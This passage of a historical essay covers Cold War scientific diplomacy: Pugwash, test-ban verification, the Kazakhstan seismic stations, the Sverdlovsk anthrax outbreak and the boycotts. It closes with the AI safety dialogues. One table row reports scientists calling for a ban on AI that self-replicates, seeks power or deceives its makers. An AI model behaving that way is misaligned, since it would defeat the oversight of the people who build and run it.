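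The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, answered a question about the black boxes in Parliament on 22 November. According to Hansard (1962), the official record of debates, he credited the six scientists, said the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified tremors, and thought any idea that might narrow the gap with Moscow deserved careful consideration. Less than four months after the scientists suggested the boxes, the Soviet government had proposed placing three of them inside the Soviet Union, and this was the subject of another question on 19 December (Hansard, 1962).

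The offer did not produce an agreement. The British minister replied in December that the boxes could not identify every tremor, so some on-site inspection would still be necessary. Washington and Moscow then failed to agree on how many inspections there should be, partly because of a misunderstanding about the number. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, the only ones the boxes would have helped to detect, so the boxes were not needed.

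British Pugwash (2025) nevertheless lists the 1962 meeting among the influences on the treaty. The discussion may have helped by showing each government that the other was willing to bargain, but the boxes did not solve the problem of cheating. British Pugwash also gives October 1963 as the date of signing, but that is when the treaty came into force.

The idea may also have travelled in the opposite direction, from Moscow to the scientists. The Party had briefed its delegates in detail at every conference for which Lüscher found instructions, so the three Soviet scientists had probably cleared the proposal before signing it. Officials in Moscow may have used them to see how the Americans would react. That would still have been useful, since a government can disown a professor's suggestion more easily than a diplomat's, but the scientists would have been passing on a message rather than changing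 anyone's mind.

The evidence is better on the American side. Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in 1960 and reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. In a 1987 letter, he wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important" to his efforts for the ban. The historian Paul Rubinson, who quotes the letter in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, considers the months around the treaty the high point of Pugwash's influence in Washington. Wiesner wrote the letter more than twenty years after the treaty and was judging his own achievement, but he made his report to the State Department at the time.

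Other causes were at least as strong. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fell between the scientists' proposal and the Soviet offer, and it left both governments eager to reduce the risk of war. Public fear of fallout had been growing for years. Both governments knew about the crisis and the public fear without any conference, but the scientists who had been discussing a ban since 1957 had proposals ready.

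Wiesner's contacts also left him open to criticism. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, less than a year after the Moscow conference. At the Senate's hearings on the treaty in 1963, conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of having lied to him in Moscow while their government was planning tests. The scientists may not have known about the plans. Either way, an assurance from someone who does not control the weapons is at most evidence of what that person believes. Wiesner's critics could use such assurances to make him look naive.

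### The case against missile defence

At Pugwash's January 1964 meeting in Udaipur, India, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who took over the Soviet group that year, argued that the Soviet Union should have a defence against missiles. Most people in Moscow would have found this obvious. Pugwash's *Como workshop on Nuclear Stability and Missile Defenses* cites the Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin's phrase "defense is good, offense is bad".

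American scientists argued the opposite that year. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, they said that a determined enemy could overcome an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, and that building one would make the enemy add missiles, so both sides would spend more without becoming safer. They proposed a treaty to limit such systems.

The most unsettling argument against missile defence involves a surprise attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. Against a full attack this is almost useless, since 900 get through. But if the side with the defence strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the other side has only 100 left for its reply, and the defence can stop them all. So the other side has to build many more missiles or be ready to launch early in a crisis. The defence therefore makes war more likely, even if those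 who build it only want protection.

This argument took more than one conference to gain acceptance, and the small group that Szilard had proposed was a place to keep discussing it. That group became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, with Doty as the American chairman. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who went to Moscow with the group, recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that it met in the headquarters of the Soviet Academy.

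The National Security Archive, a Washington research centre that publishes declassified documents, has the record of one meeting, held from 28 to 30 December in a year before 1969. The agenda covered strategic problems, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, Vietnam and US-Soviet relations. Millionshchikov led the Soviet side, which included Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, and Aleksandr Shchukin, who later joined the official Soviet delegation to the arms talks. Wiesner attended, as did Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969 and later negotiated with Moscow on missiles.

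Physics Today credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government to limit missile defence, and so contributing to the ABM Treaty of May 1972, which restricted each country to two defended sites. It is well documented that Millionshchikov argued for missile defence in 1964, that the two groups met repeatedly and discussed strategy, and that the Soviet government had accepted strict limits by 1972. It is much harder to establish what the two physicists told Soviet leaders and whether it changed any decision.

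The timing suggests that any persuasion was slow. In June 1967, more than three years after Udaipur, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed Kosygin on missile defence at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin defended it. The American physicist Murray Gell-Mann remembered that the idea of restricting defences around cities had by then "caught hold a little bit in both governments", and that the war in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed an agreement. He also misdated Glassboro to 1965, which is a reason to be careful about using recollections as evidence of who convinced whom and when.

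The Soviet government had other reasons to change its mind. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly. Once the United States had decided to build its own system, a treaty gave Moscow a way to stop a competitor with better electronics. These reasons could have led military planners to recommend the treaty without any influence from Pugwash.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study by a researcher interested in whether philanthropists should fund private diplomacy, examines whether the discussions influenced the treaty. In a reply to a reader, the researcher judged that if the discussions had any effect, it was to make Soviet negotiators propose extensive limits and want a broad agreement. The researcher thought they were probably not necessary for the treaty, however, because ordinary bargaining could have produced the same result. This seems about right,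 since the evidence supports only the claim that the scientists may have made a treaty more likely or broader.

### How much did the scientists matter?

The more optimistic historians and political scientists see Pugwash as a way for new ideas to enter closed governments. In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler explained nuclear arms control through the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts whose knowledge gives them authority on a problem and who share an understanding of what causes it and what would help. Officials facing an unfamiliar technology turn to such experts and gradually adopt their way of thinking. Kraft and Sachse report that Adler called Pugwash a kind of "switchboard" through which experts made and kept up their connections.

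The concept fits the missile defence case fairly well, since the Americans brought a theory of what drives an arms race and some influential Soviets came to share it. It fits the earlier years badly, because Topchiev rejected the theory of deterrence in 1959, and that same year the seismologists could not agree on how to read their instruments. This evidence suggests that the meetings helped create a shared understanding over a decade, and that organisers could not assume it at the start.

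Matthew Evangelista went further in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), arguing that contacts across borders gave scientists opportunities to influence even authoritarian leaders. Power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that outsiders had few ways to get an idea heard, but an idea that reached the top could quickly become policy. Khrushchev is his best example. In the closing commentary of Kraft and Sachse's volume, Evangelista recalls that the Soviet foreign ministry preferred organisations friendlier to communism, and that Khrushchev overruled it after meeting and corresponding with Szilard.

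The historians in that volume used many more archives and wrote more about government control. The files Lüscher used contain instructions, surveillance records and reports written to please. Rubinson found that Western governments also tried to steer the conferences. The State Department "discreetly" briefed American participants, and in 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether Washington planned to plant official views in that year's meeting.

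Rubinson's main finding is that access to government could disappear very quickly. In 1961 Senator Thomas Dodd published a report portraying American participants as dupes of Soviet propaganda, but it did little damage while Kennedy was president. Lyndon Johnson was more afraid of such attacks. In September 1964 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused to send the conference the customary presidential greeting. That year a senior State Department official, Llewellyn Thompson, also complained that a Pugwash statement against a planned NATO nuclear force served Soviet propaganda.

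The Americans probably had to accept the statements to keep the conversations going. Another American diplomat, Foy Kohler, understood that the Americans regarded them as "bacon" for the Soviet delegates to take home. Millionshchikov needed something to show the Party, and a paragraph criticising American policy was convenient for that. But each such paragraph made it harder for the Americans to get a hearing in Washington. Bernard Feld, who chaired the American group, thought the Soviets' small propaganda gains were worth accepting. At the next meeting, in Venice in 1965, he nevertheless kept closer to the official line than he would have liked, because he felt that Washington was testing the group.

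The disagreement arises partly because the accounts cover different years. Kraft and Sachse explain that most of their contributors concentrate on 1955 to 1965, when the Party's hold was tight and Pugwash was new. The decisive Soviet change on missile defence came later, and Lüscher himself thinks the Soviet group found more ways to set its own agenda under Millionshchikov. Evidence of detailed instructions in 1958 is therefore a poor guide to what Artsimovich could say in private in 1967.

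Evangelista interviewed Soviet scientists and officials, but he now says that in 1999 he had examined very little of the Russian archives. He found a draft memorandum from September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty, in which Soviet members assessed fifteen years of Pugwash for the Academy's leadership. The memorandum is valuable as a record from the time, but its writers had good reason to impress the institution that paid for their travel. Pugwash's claims about its own influence call for the same caution. In a newsletter, Pugwash (1964) claimed there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations in 1962, based on the similarity between them.

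Evangelista also fairly complains that many chapters in the newer work are "curiously devoid" of discussion of whether Pugwash affected war and peace. Archived instructions can show that the Party tried to control its scientists, but not that the scientists had no effect on the Party. Topchiev's career suggests that control and influence went together, since the Party was unlikely to read proposals from a delegate it did not trust.

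Garwin gave perhaps the most balanced verdict at the time, writing in October 1967 that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", but that their discussions had educated people, "some of whom are very important". Kissinger and Shchukin had both met with the study group before they dealt with missiles officially. Such influence is real but nearly impossible to measure, because nobody can say what either man would have thought without it.

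### China leaves and comes back

The Chinese government allowed a scientist to attend Pugwash conferences but later withdrew its permission. Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University, attended the first conference in 1957 and was the only Chinese participant at two more. Gordon Barrett, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, found that Chinese foreign affairs officials selected Zhou, prepared him and debriefed him afterwards, much as the Soviet Communist Party did with Topchiev.

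By September 1960 officials in Beijing had turned against the conferences. They thought Soviet, American and British interests dominated the meetings, and that China could not use them as it used other international organisations. Zhou supported this view in writing, perhaps because it had become the safe position. He still led a delegation to Moscow that November, mainly to keep up the appearance of Sino-Soviet friendship. After that China stopped answering invitations. The American organisers had meanwhile distanced themselves from Eaton, whose praise for Moscow embarrassed them. Chinese officials liked Eaton's views and took the break as another sign of "reactionary" American influence.

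China was absent from Pugwash when it tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, the years when meeting its scientists would have been most useful. Individual Pugwash members kept trying to arrange contact. In 1965 the American biophysicist Alexander Rich asked for help from Dorothy Hodgkin, a British Nobel laureate in chemistry with friends in China and Ghana. She spoke to Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, and to the Chinese ambassador there, and the Ghana Academy of Sciences was willing to host a small meeting without the Pugwash name. The plan collapsed after a coup removed Nkrumah in February 1966. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed even without the coup, since the Americans wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Chinese bomb.

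The Cultural Revolution then cut most contacts between Chinese scientists and foreigners. Hodgkin visited Zhou in Beijing in 1972. When she encouraged him to attend the 1977 conference, he declined in a letter full of official language. Chinese officials would have handled any foreign correspondence with him, and Barrett reads the letter as a signal that Chinese politics was still too unsettled.

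When China and Vietnam went to war in 1979, Moisei Markov, the chairman of the Soviet group, urged Pugwash to appeal directly to the Chinese government. He said the ideology of China's leaders contradicted everything Pugwash stood for. Hodgkin and her colleagues did not want to be used in the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, and proposed a private meeting in London instead for scientists from the countries involved. The Vietnamese ambassador in Paris wanted Chinese troops to leave first, and Zhou would discuss only Vietnam's war in Cambodia, so the meeting never took place.

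Face-to-face contact worked better. On 13 July 1979, Martin Kaplan, Pugwash's secretary-general, met Zhou at lunch in the canteen of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Kaplan's friends had arranged the meeting to look accidental, and the two men could talk without an official reading their letters. China still took six more years to return. The Federation of American Scientists reported that organised disarmament meetings became possible in China only in 1984, well into Deng Xiaoping's reforms.

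Zhou led the Chinese delegation to the 1985 conference in Campinas, Brazil. The persistence of Hodgkin, Kaplan and others meant that someone in Beijing knew whom to contact, though it did not determine when China returned. Zhou, by then in his eighties, joined Pugwash's governing council and helped to organise its 1991 conference in Beijing.

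## What scientists could check, and what they had to take on trust

Western scientists usually left Pugwash meetings with an impression of what their Soviet colleagues believed. In the summer of 1986, a few American seismologists worked in Kazakhstan and brought back recordings of ground motion near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Other seismologists could study the recordings without having to judge whether a Soviet colleague was sincere.

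### Three stations in Kazakhstan

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a newspaper report from July 1986. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to test that claim by setting up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the group's first-year cost at $2.4 million.

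Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist and Academy vice-president who led the Soviet side, could not admit foreigners with seismometers without permission, which came from the top of the Communist Party. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, accepted a memorandum that six senior officials had written two weeks earlier, including the foreign and defence ministers, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons and a deputy head of the KGB. It also told the Party's propaganda department to promote the project through an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations.

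*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, says they set up the first station on 9 July. So the Americans were already at work when the Party formally approved the project, and Velikhov had either obtained informal permission or gambled on getting it. The KGB and the nuclear weapons ministry could have stopped the equipment at the border, so their agreement probably mattered more than the Academy's.

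One of the seismologists NRDC chose told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives other than science, and the Party's resolution shows that he was right. He also said that this didn't prevent valuable experiments. He was right about that too, because the host's motives don't change what a seismometer records.

The seismic stations stood at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, within 200 kilometres of the test site near Semipalatinsk. The Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* described the measurements as the first the Soviet government had ever let foreigners make independently on its soil. The team started with instruments on the surface and planned to put more sensitive ones in boreholes 300 feet deep, where wind and traffic cause less noise. It expected the borehole instruments to detect explosions on the test site as small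 as a few tons of TNT.

Such sensitivity mattered even though both governments observed a limit of 150,000 tons, because a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which can muffle the tremor by a factor of about 70. A secret test of 1,000 tons would then look like one of about 14 tons, and distant stations could easily miss it.

In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet partners set off three large chemical explosions in the region. They knew exactly where and when each one happened, so they could measure how well the stations detected it and how efficiently the rock carried high-frequency waves.

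The stations never monitored a Soviet nuclear test. The Soviet Union was not testing in the first months, and after testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test. The project still showed that close monitoring was technically possible and that Moscow would accept some of it.

### From the recordings to the debate

The project may have influenced Congress before it had produced much data. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first binding moratorium it had adopted. According to NRDC, the vote passed because moderate members saw the stations as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. NRDC wanted a test ban and had an interest in claiming credit. House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision a few days before Reagan and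 Gorbachev met in Iceland.

The recordings were relevant to a narrower dispute, over American accusations that the Soviet Union was testing bombs above the 150-kiloton limit. Analysts estimated a bomb's power from the strength of its tremor, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. The hot rock there absorbs more of the seismic waves than the old, cold rock of eastern Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test measured roughly 0.35 higher in magnitude than a Nevada test of the same power. Magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in power, so an analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate a Soviet bomb's power by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.35/0.75, or about three. A legal 120-kiloton test would look like one of about 350 kilotons.

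American government analysts did correct for the rock, but several seismologists had said for years that they did not correct enough, and measurements close to the site supported the seismologists. In a Russian history of the project, Амрамина and Пилипенко credit the finding that the allegations of breaches were mistaken with getting stalled talks between the governments moving. That probably overstates the three stations' effect, since Gorbachev was making concessions on many subjects at the time. But the finding did weaken a specific accusation that had stood in the way of the talks.

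The Reagan administration would let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device for measuring the power of large explosions. Moscow replied that seismologists from this project were the wrong delegation for that, and they came to the United States in November 1986 without visiting the sites. In 1988 the two governments carried out a similar exchange officially, and each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

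### A warhead on deck

NRDC and the Academy next tried to detect a nuclear warhead on a ship. In the negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons, the governments could not agree on sea-launched cruise missiles. A nuclear cruise missile can look the same as a conventional one, and the US Navy refused to confirm or deny which kind a ship carried. In December 1987 Washington reluctantly agreed to joint experiments on the problem. Cochran, the NRDC physicist who had conceived the seismic project, complained in 1989 that Washington had done nothing to carry them out and had opposed his own group's attempt.

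That attempt took place on 5 July 1989 off Yalta, on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, which had one nuclear-armed missile in a forward launcher. Neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders bring such a precise detector so close to one of its warheads. Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. The American detector used a very pure germanium crystal and was precise enough to tell the two metals apart. On the launch tube, it detected gamma rays from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. It could probably have identified them from four metres away, but the readings did not reveal the details of the warhead's design.

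Soviet scientists instead flew a helicopter around the ship at a distance of 30 to 80 metres and counted the neutrons that came from the warhead, according to Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026). Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues wrote that the system's designers meant it to find a single warhead at up to 100 or 150 metres. The Soviet Navy had evidently been working on the problem for some time.

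The *Slava* was an easy case because the launcher stood in the open without shielding and the hosts had told the visitors where the warhead was. A warhead deep inside a submarine or behind thick lead would be much harder to detect. The experiment still showed that outsiders could confirm a declared warhead at close range without learning how to build it. Washington did not change its position, and the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons left out sea-launched cruise missiles. Each government simply declared how many nuclear ones it planned to deploy.

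### Two or three, or eight to ten

A quarter of a century earlier, the negotiators of a complete test ban had no such stations, and they could not agree on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev came to believe that Washington would accept two or three inspections, although it was asking for eight to ten.

The American figure came from a rule of thumb that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained in his own defence after the talks went wrong (Dean 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). He had wanted to inspect one in every five tremors that might be either an earthquake or a bomb. Soviet scientists thought their country had no more than 60 of these a year, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and Washington asked for up to 20. By autumn 1962, better instruments let Dean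 lower the number to between eight and ten.

On 15 August 1962, in Dean's hotel room in Geneva, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told Dean and Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, that inspection was an "entirely political" problem. He refused Wiesner's offer to send scientists to Moscow to discuss the technical side. *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, the State Department cable about the meeting, records that the Americans now felt sure there was "no misunderstanding of position in either direction".

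The misunderstanding probably began with the word "small". On 30 October Dean told Kuznetsov that the United States had in mind a small number of inspections, without giving a figure. On 7 November Kuznetsov reminded him of the word, and Dean specified eight to ten. Afterwards a Soviet aide named Timerbaev checked the figure with Dean's colleague and repeated it correctly, according to the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*. The American documents cannot show whether Khrushchev received the correct figure, or received it but trusted another source more.

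Even the American accounts of the 7 November meeting differ. Dean recalled that Kuznetsov read out a message from Khrushchev allowing no more than two or three inspections, and only by invitation. Less than a week after Dean wrote this, William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, told the Geneva conference that the Soviet position on 7 November had excluded any inspection. Perhaps Foster did not count an inspection that the host could refuse. If two American officials could describe the same meeting differently within four months, a Soviet listener could plausibly have misunderstood it too.

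A private conversation may have done more damage. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited Moscow on an errand for the Vatican, told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, what a Soviet official named Zhukov had said to him. Zhukov claimed to have heard from Wiesner himself that two or three inspections would be enough, and said that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected them. *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* therefore records Cousins's account of Zhukov's account of what Wiesner said. Members of the Kennedy administration later said instead that Wiesner had sketched a bargain to a Soviet scientist, in which Moscow would offer a few inspections, Washington would lower its own figure, and they would settle on a number in between. If that is right, Khrushchev made the Soviet offer and expected the Americans to sign.

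On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and three of the sealed seismic stations, or "black boxes", that scientists at Pugwash had proposed. He described the boxes as a British idea that the United States had accepted. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that he had heard of the idea as a Soviet proposal. He added that the Americans who signed the proposal had spoken as individuals and that none was a seismologist. The six scientists' signatures let each leader think that the idea came from the other side.

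Foster met Soviet envoys ten times in January 1963. He called the gap between the two sides narrow and suggested discussing how inspections would work before returning to the number. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*, his counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, replied that two or three inspections was a basis for agreement, not for bargaining. Khrushchev believed these were the Americans' own terms, but the Americans were treating them as an opening bid. The Soviet government ended the talks on 31 January.

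In April, Kennedy tried to repair the harm. His *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* denied that his government had ever adopted the lower number but called the episode "an honest misunderstanding". Rusk's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador* records that the ambassador asked him whether Kennedy could persuade Congress to accept two or three inspections if he put his full prestige behind them. Rusk answered that he would have to oppose such a treaty himself.

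By then Washington had come down to seven inspections a year. Wiesner's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* proposed a way to close the remaining gap with Khrushchev's three a year. The United States could accept 15 inspections over five years for the whole country and add ten over the same period for the remote Kurile Islands alone, which had about 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes and no important military bases. That would average five a year, with up to seven in a single year. Wiesner also thought the black boxes added so little that the United States could do without them.

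His plan came late. In July Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would still accept the boxes but not even one inspection, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The three governments then agreed on the partial ban of 1963, which left underground tests legal and needed no inspectors.

The misunderstanding was probably not the only cause of the failure. The two sides remained at three and seven for months after each knew the other's number, and Wiesner himself doubted whether Moscow still wanted a ban. Llewellyn Thompson, the outgoing American ambassador, had also warned in July 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that inspectors would look for his missiles, in a message quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. But Khrushchev had made a concession he disliked because he believed it would settle the matter, and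 when it didn't, he had little reason to make another.

### Tainted meat

Kuznetsov and Dean were at least trying to make their positions clear, but on biological weapons the Soviet government set out to deceive. It signed the convention banning them in 1972, which had no provision for inspections, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and operated partly through Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist well known abroad and, like Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, was among those who urged the leadership to use the new genetics for weapons.

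In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. When rumours of an accident reached the West, American intelligence officers looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site known as Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister.

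Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, tried to settle the question by asking Soviet colleagues. He discussed the outbreak with health officials in Moscow in 1986. In 1988 Soviet physicians toured American cities and showed autopsy photographs, including some of damaged intestines, which fitted the meat story. Meselson judged the story plausible because anthrax in livestock was common in the region and people had fallen ill over several weeks, while most experts expected a single cloud of spores to kill within days. But every piece of evidence had come through officials of a government with a great deal to hide, and the city was closed to foreigners.

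The Soviet physicians may not all have been lying. The secret was military, and a doctor who had seen only some of the patients could have believed the official account. The effect on Meselson was the same, because a sincere witness with selected evidence can mislead a visitor as much as a liar can, and is usually more convincing.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said publicly that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. The samples indicated that the victims had inhaled anthrax. The team collected names and dates of death from gravestones, then asked relatives where each victim had been in the first days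 of April. Meselson had worried that families would throw the interviewers out, but he told Brickley in *Matthew Meselson* that "everybody gave them tea and cake".

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) shows that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military site to the city's southern edge. Sheep and cattle had died farther south along the same line, some more than 40 kilometres away. Weather records showed a northerly wind along that line on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. It also found that some victims had become ill up to six weeks later, which removed the main medical argument against a single release.

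Contaminated meat could not explain why the anthrax cases lay in a straight line downwind of an army laboratory. "This is definitive proof," Meselson told The Moscow Times (*Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*). General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who headed Yeltsin's committee on the chemical and biological conventions, had continued to doubt publicly that the military site was responsible.

The cause of the leak is less certain. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. He also said that hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city centre. His account depends on his word, because Russia had not let Western inspectors into the site.

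Meselson investigated the same outbreak twice. In the 1980s he relied on what officials chose to show him and reached the wrong answer. In 1992 he could choose whom to ask, such as a widow who remembered her husband's shift at the ceramics factory and had no idea which answer would suit the army.

### Sakharov, Orlov and the boycotts

Many Western scientists refused to meet Soviet colleagues officially during those years because the Soviet government was punishing scientists who spoke freely. Yuri Orlov, a physicist, founded a group in Moscow in 1976 to report on human rights. In 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five of internal exile. In January 1980 the authorities seized Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. They sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, after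 he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan.

In 1979 about 2,400 American scientists pledged to restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union over the treatment of Orlov and another prisoner, Anatoly Shcharansky. After Sakharov's exile, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint symposia with the Soviet Academy. But it made an exception for international security and arms control, where the stakes were highest. In 1980 it set up a committee on the subject, which began meeting regularly with Soviet scientists the following year.

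The case for a boycott rested on more than outrage. Every Soviet delegate knew what had happened to Sakharov, so his exile made everything the others said abroad less credible. An American who heard a Soviet physicist defend his government's position could not tell whether the physicist believed it. Staying away also denied the Soviet Academy the foreign respect its leaders wanted, and some prisoners' families asked Western colleagues to keep up the pressure.

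A complete boycott would have prevented the seismic project. When NRDC signed its agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986, Orlov was in exile in Siberia and Sakharov, still a member of the Academy, was in exile in Gorky. Most of the people a boycott kept at home had not ordered Sakharov's exile. The seismologists could answer the strongest argument for staying away, because their results did not depend on whether their hosts were free to speak.

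The Soviet government freed Orlov in October 1986 as part of a deal with Washington that also released an American journalist. Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov that December to tell him he could return to Moscow. The boycotts may well have helped, since they had kept both names before the public for years and Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. But no one can separate their effect from that of Western governments or Gorbachev's own plans.

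Sakharov's freedom quickly made discussion more useful. At a forum in Moscow in February 1987, he publicly disagreed with the Soviet position that cuts in nuclear missiles must depend on limits to Reagan's planned missile defence. Two weeks later, Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles. Other advisers had urged the same step, so Sakharov may not have changed Gorbachev's mind. But foreign visitors had seen a Soviet physicist contradict his government and stay out of prison, which was better evidence of the country's direction than visits from friendly delegations.

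### Why some channels worked

Moscow opened its test site in 1986, when it was not testing and wanted the world to believe that a ban could be verified, so accurate recordings served its interests. Honest evidence about Sverdlovsk would have exposed a breach of the convention. Governments choose what they let outsiders measure, so a successful measurement on one subject is weak evidence of honesty on another. Refusing access can also be evidence. If Soviet officials had been sure that tainted meat caused the outbreak, they could have invited foreign epidemiologists to the city in 1980, and their failure to do so should have counted for more than the photographs.

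It also mattered who controlled the instruments. The Americans in Kazakhstan chose their seismometers and knew how they worked, and the KGB and the nuclear weapons ministry had accepted the arrangement in advance. A foreign tester who runs her own tests on a Chinese AI model is in a similar position. One who is only told the results is closer to Meselson in 1988.

Joint scientific work could have narrowed the dispute over how many tremors each year were truly ambiguous, but Kuznetsov refused Wiesner's offer to start it. Measurement alone could not have settled the inspection quota, because the number also depended on how much risk Washington would accept and how much intrusion Moscow would. For that part, the two sides needed a written figure. If Dean and Kuznetsov had both initialled one on 30 October, Khrushchev would have had something firmer to go on than the word "small".

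Wiesner's position made matters worse. He was both an independent-minded scientist and the president's adviser, so a Soviet listener could reasonably hear a personal idea as an offer. The same ambiguity applies to a Chinese professor who advises the State Council or a Sber executive who leads a working group on the AI law. Such people are valuable because officials listen to them. They need to say each time whether they are passing on an official position or suggesting an idea of their own, and their counterparts should ask if they don't.

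## Who is talking about advanced AI, and what has come of it

Western and Chinese scientists have met since October 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Several of the Chinese participants are in much the same position as Wiesner was, because they sign public statements under their own names and also advise the government or run institutions it funds. US and Chinese officials have met separately, but more than two years passed between their first and second sessions on AI. The scientists' private meetings have produced more detailed proposals, but only officials can commit their governments. As with Pugwash, it is hard to tell how much the proposals influenced the commitments.

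### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest thing today to the Pugwash conferences. Four computer scientists convened the first one: Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, runs the series. Participants talk in private, then draft and sign a statement. At several meetings, they have also presented it to officials.

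| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements on preparing for AI emergencies; safety guarantees for advanced systems; money for research on verification |
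| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory testing and monitoring by developers; limits on AI behaviour that an international body could help to verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, 2026 | Coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse; protection of critical infrastructure; stronger safeguards on frontier models |

The requests have become narrower. In Beijing the signatories wanted governments to ban whole categories of AI system. In London they wanted states to recognise cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They warned that within a year, people outside governments with very little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. They listed loss of control among the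 challenges further ahead. The change probably reflects how quickly models have improved at hacking. It also suits both governments' security services, which find it easier to discuss criminals and terrorists than their own countries' models.

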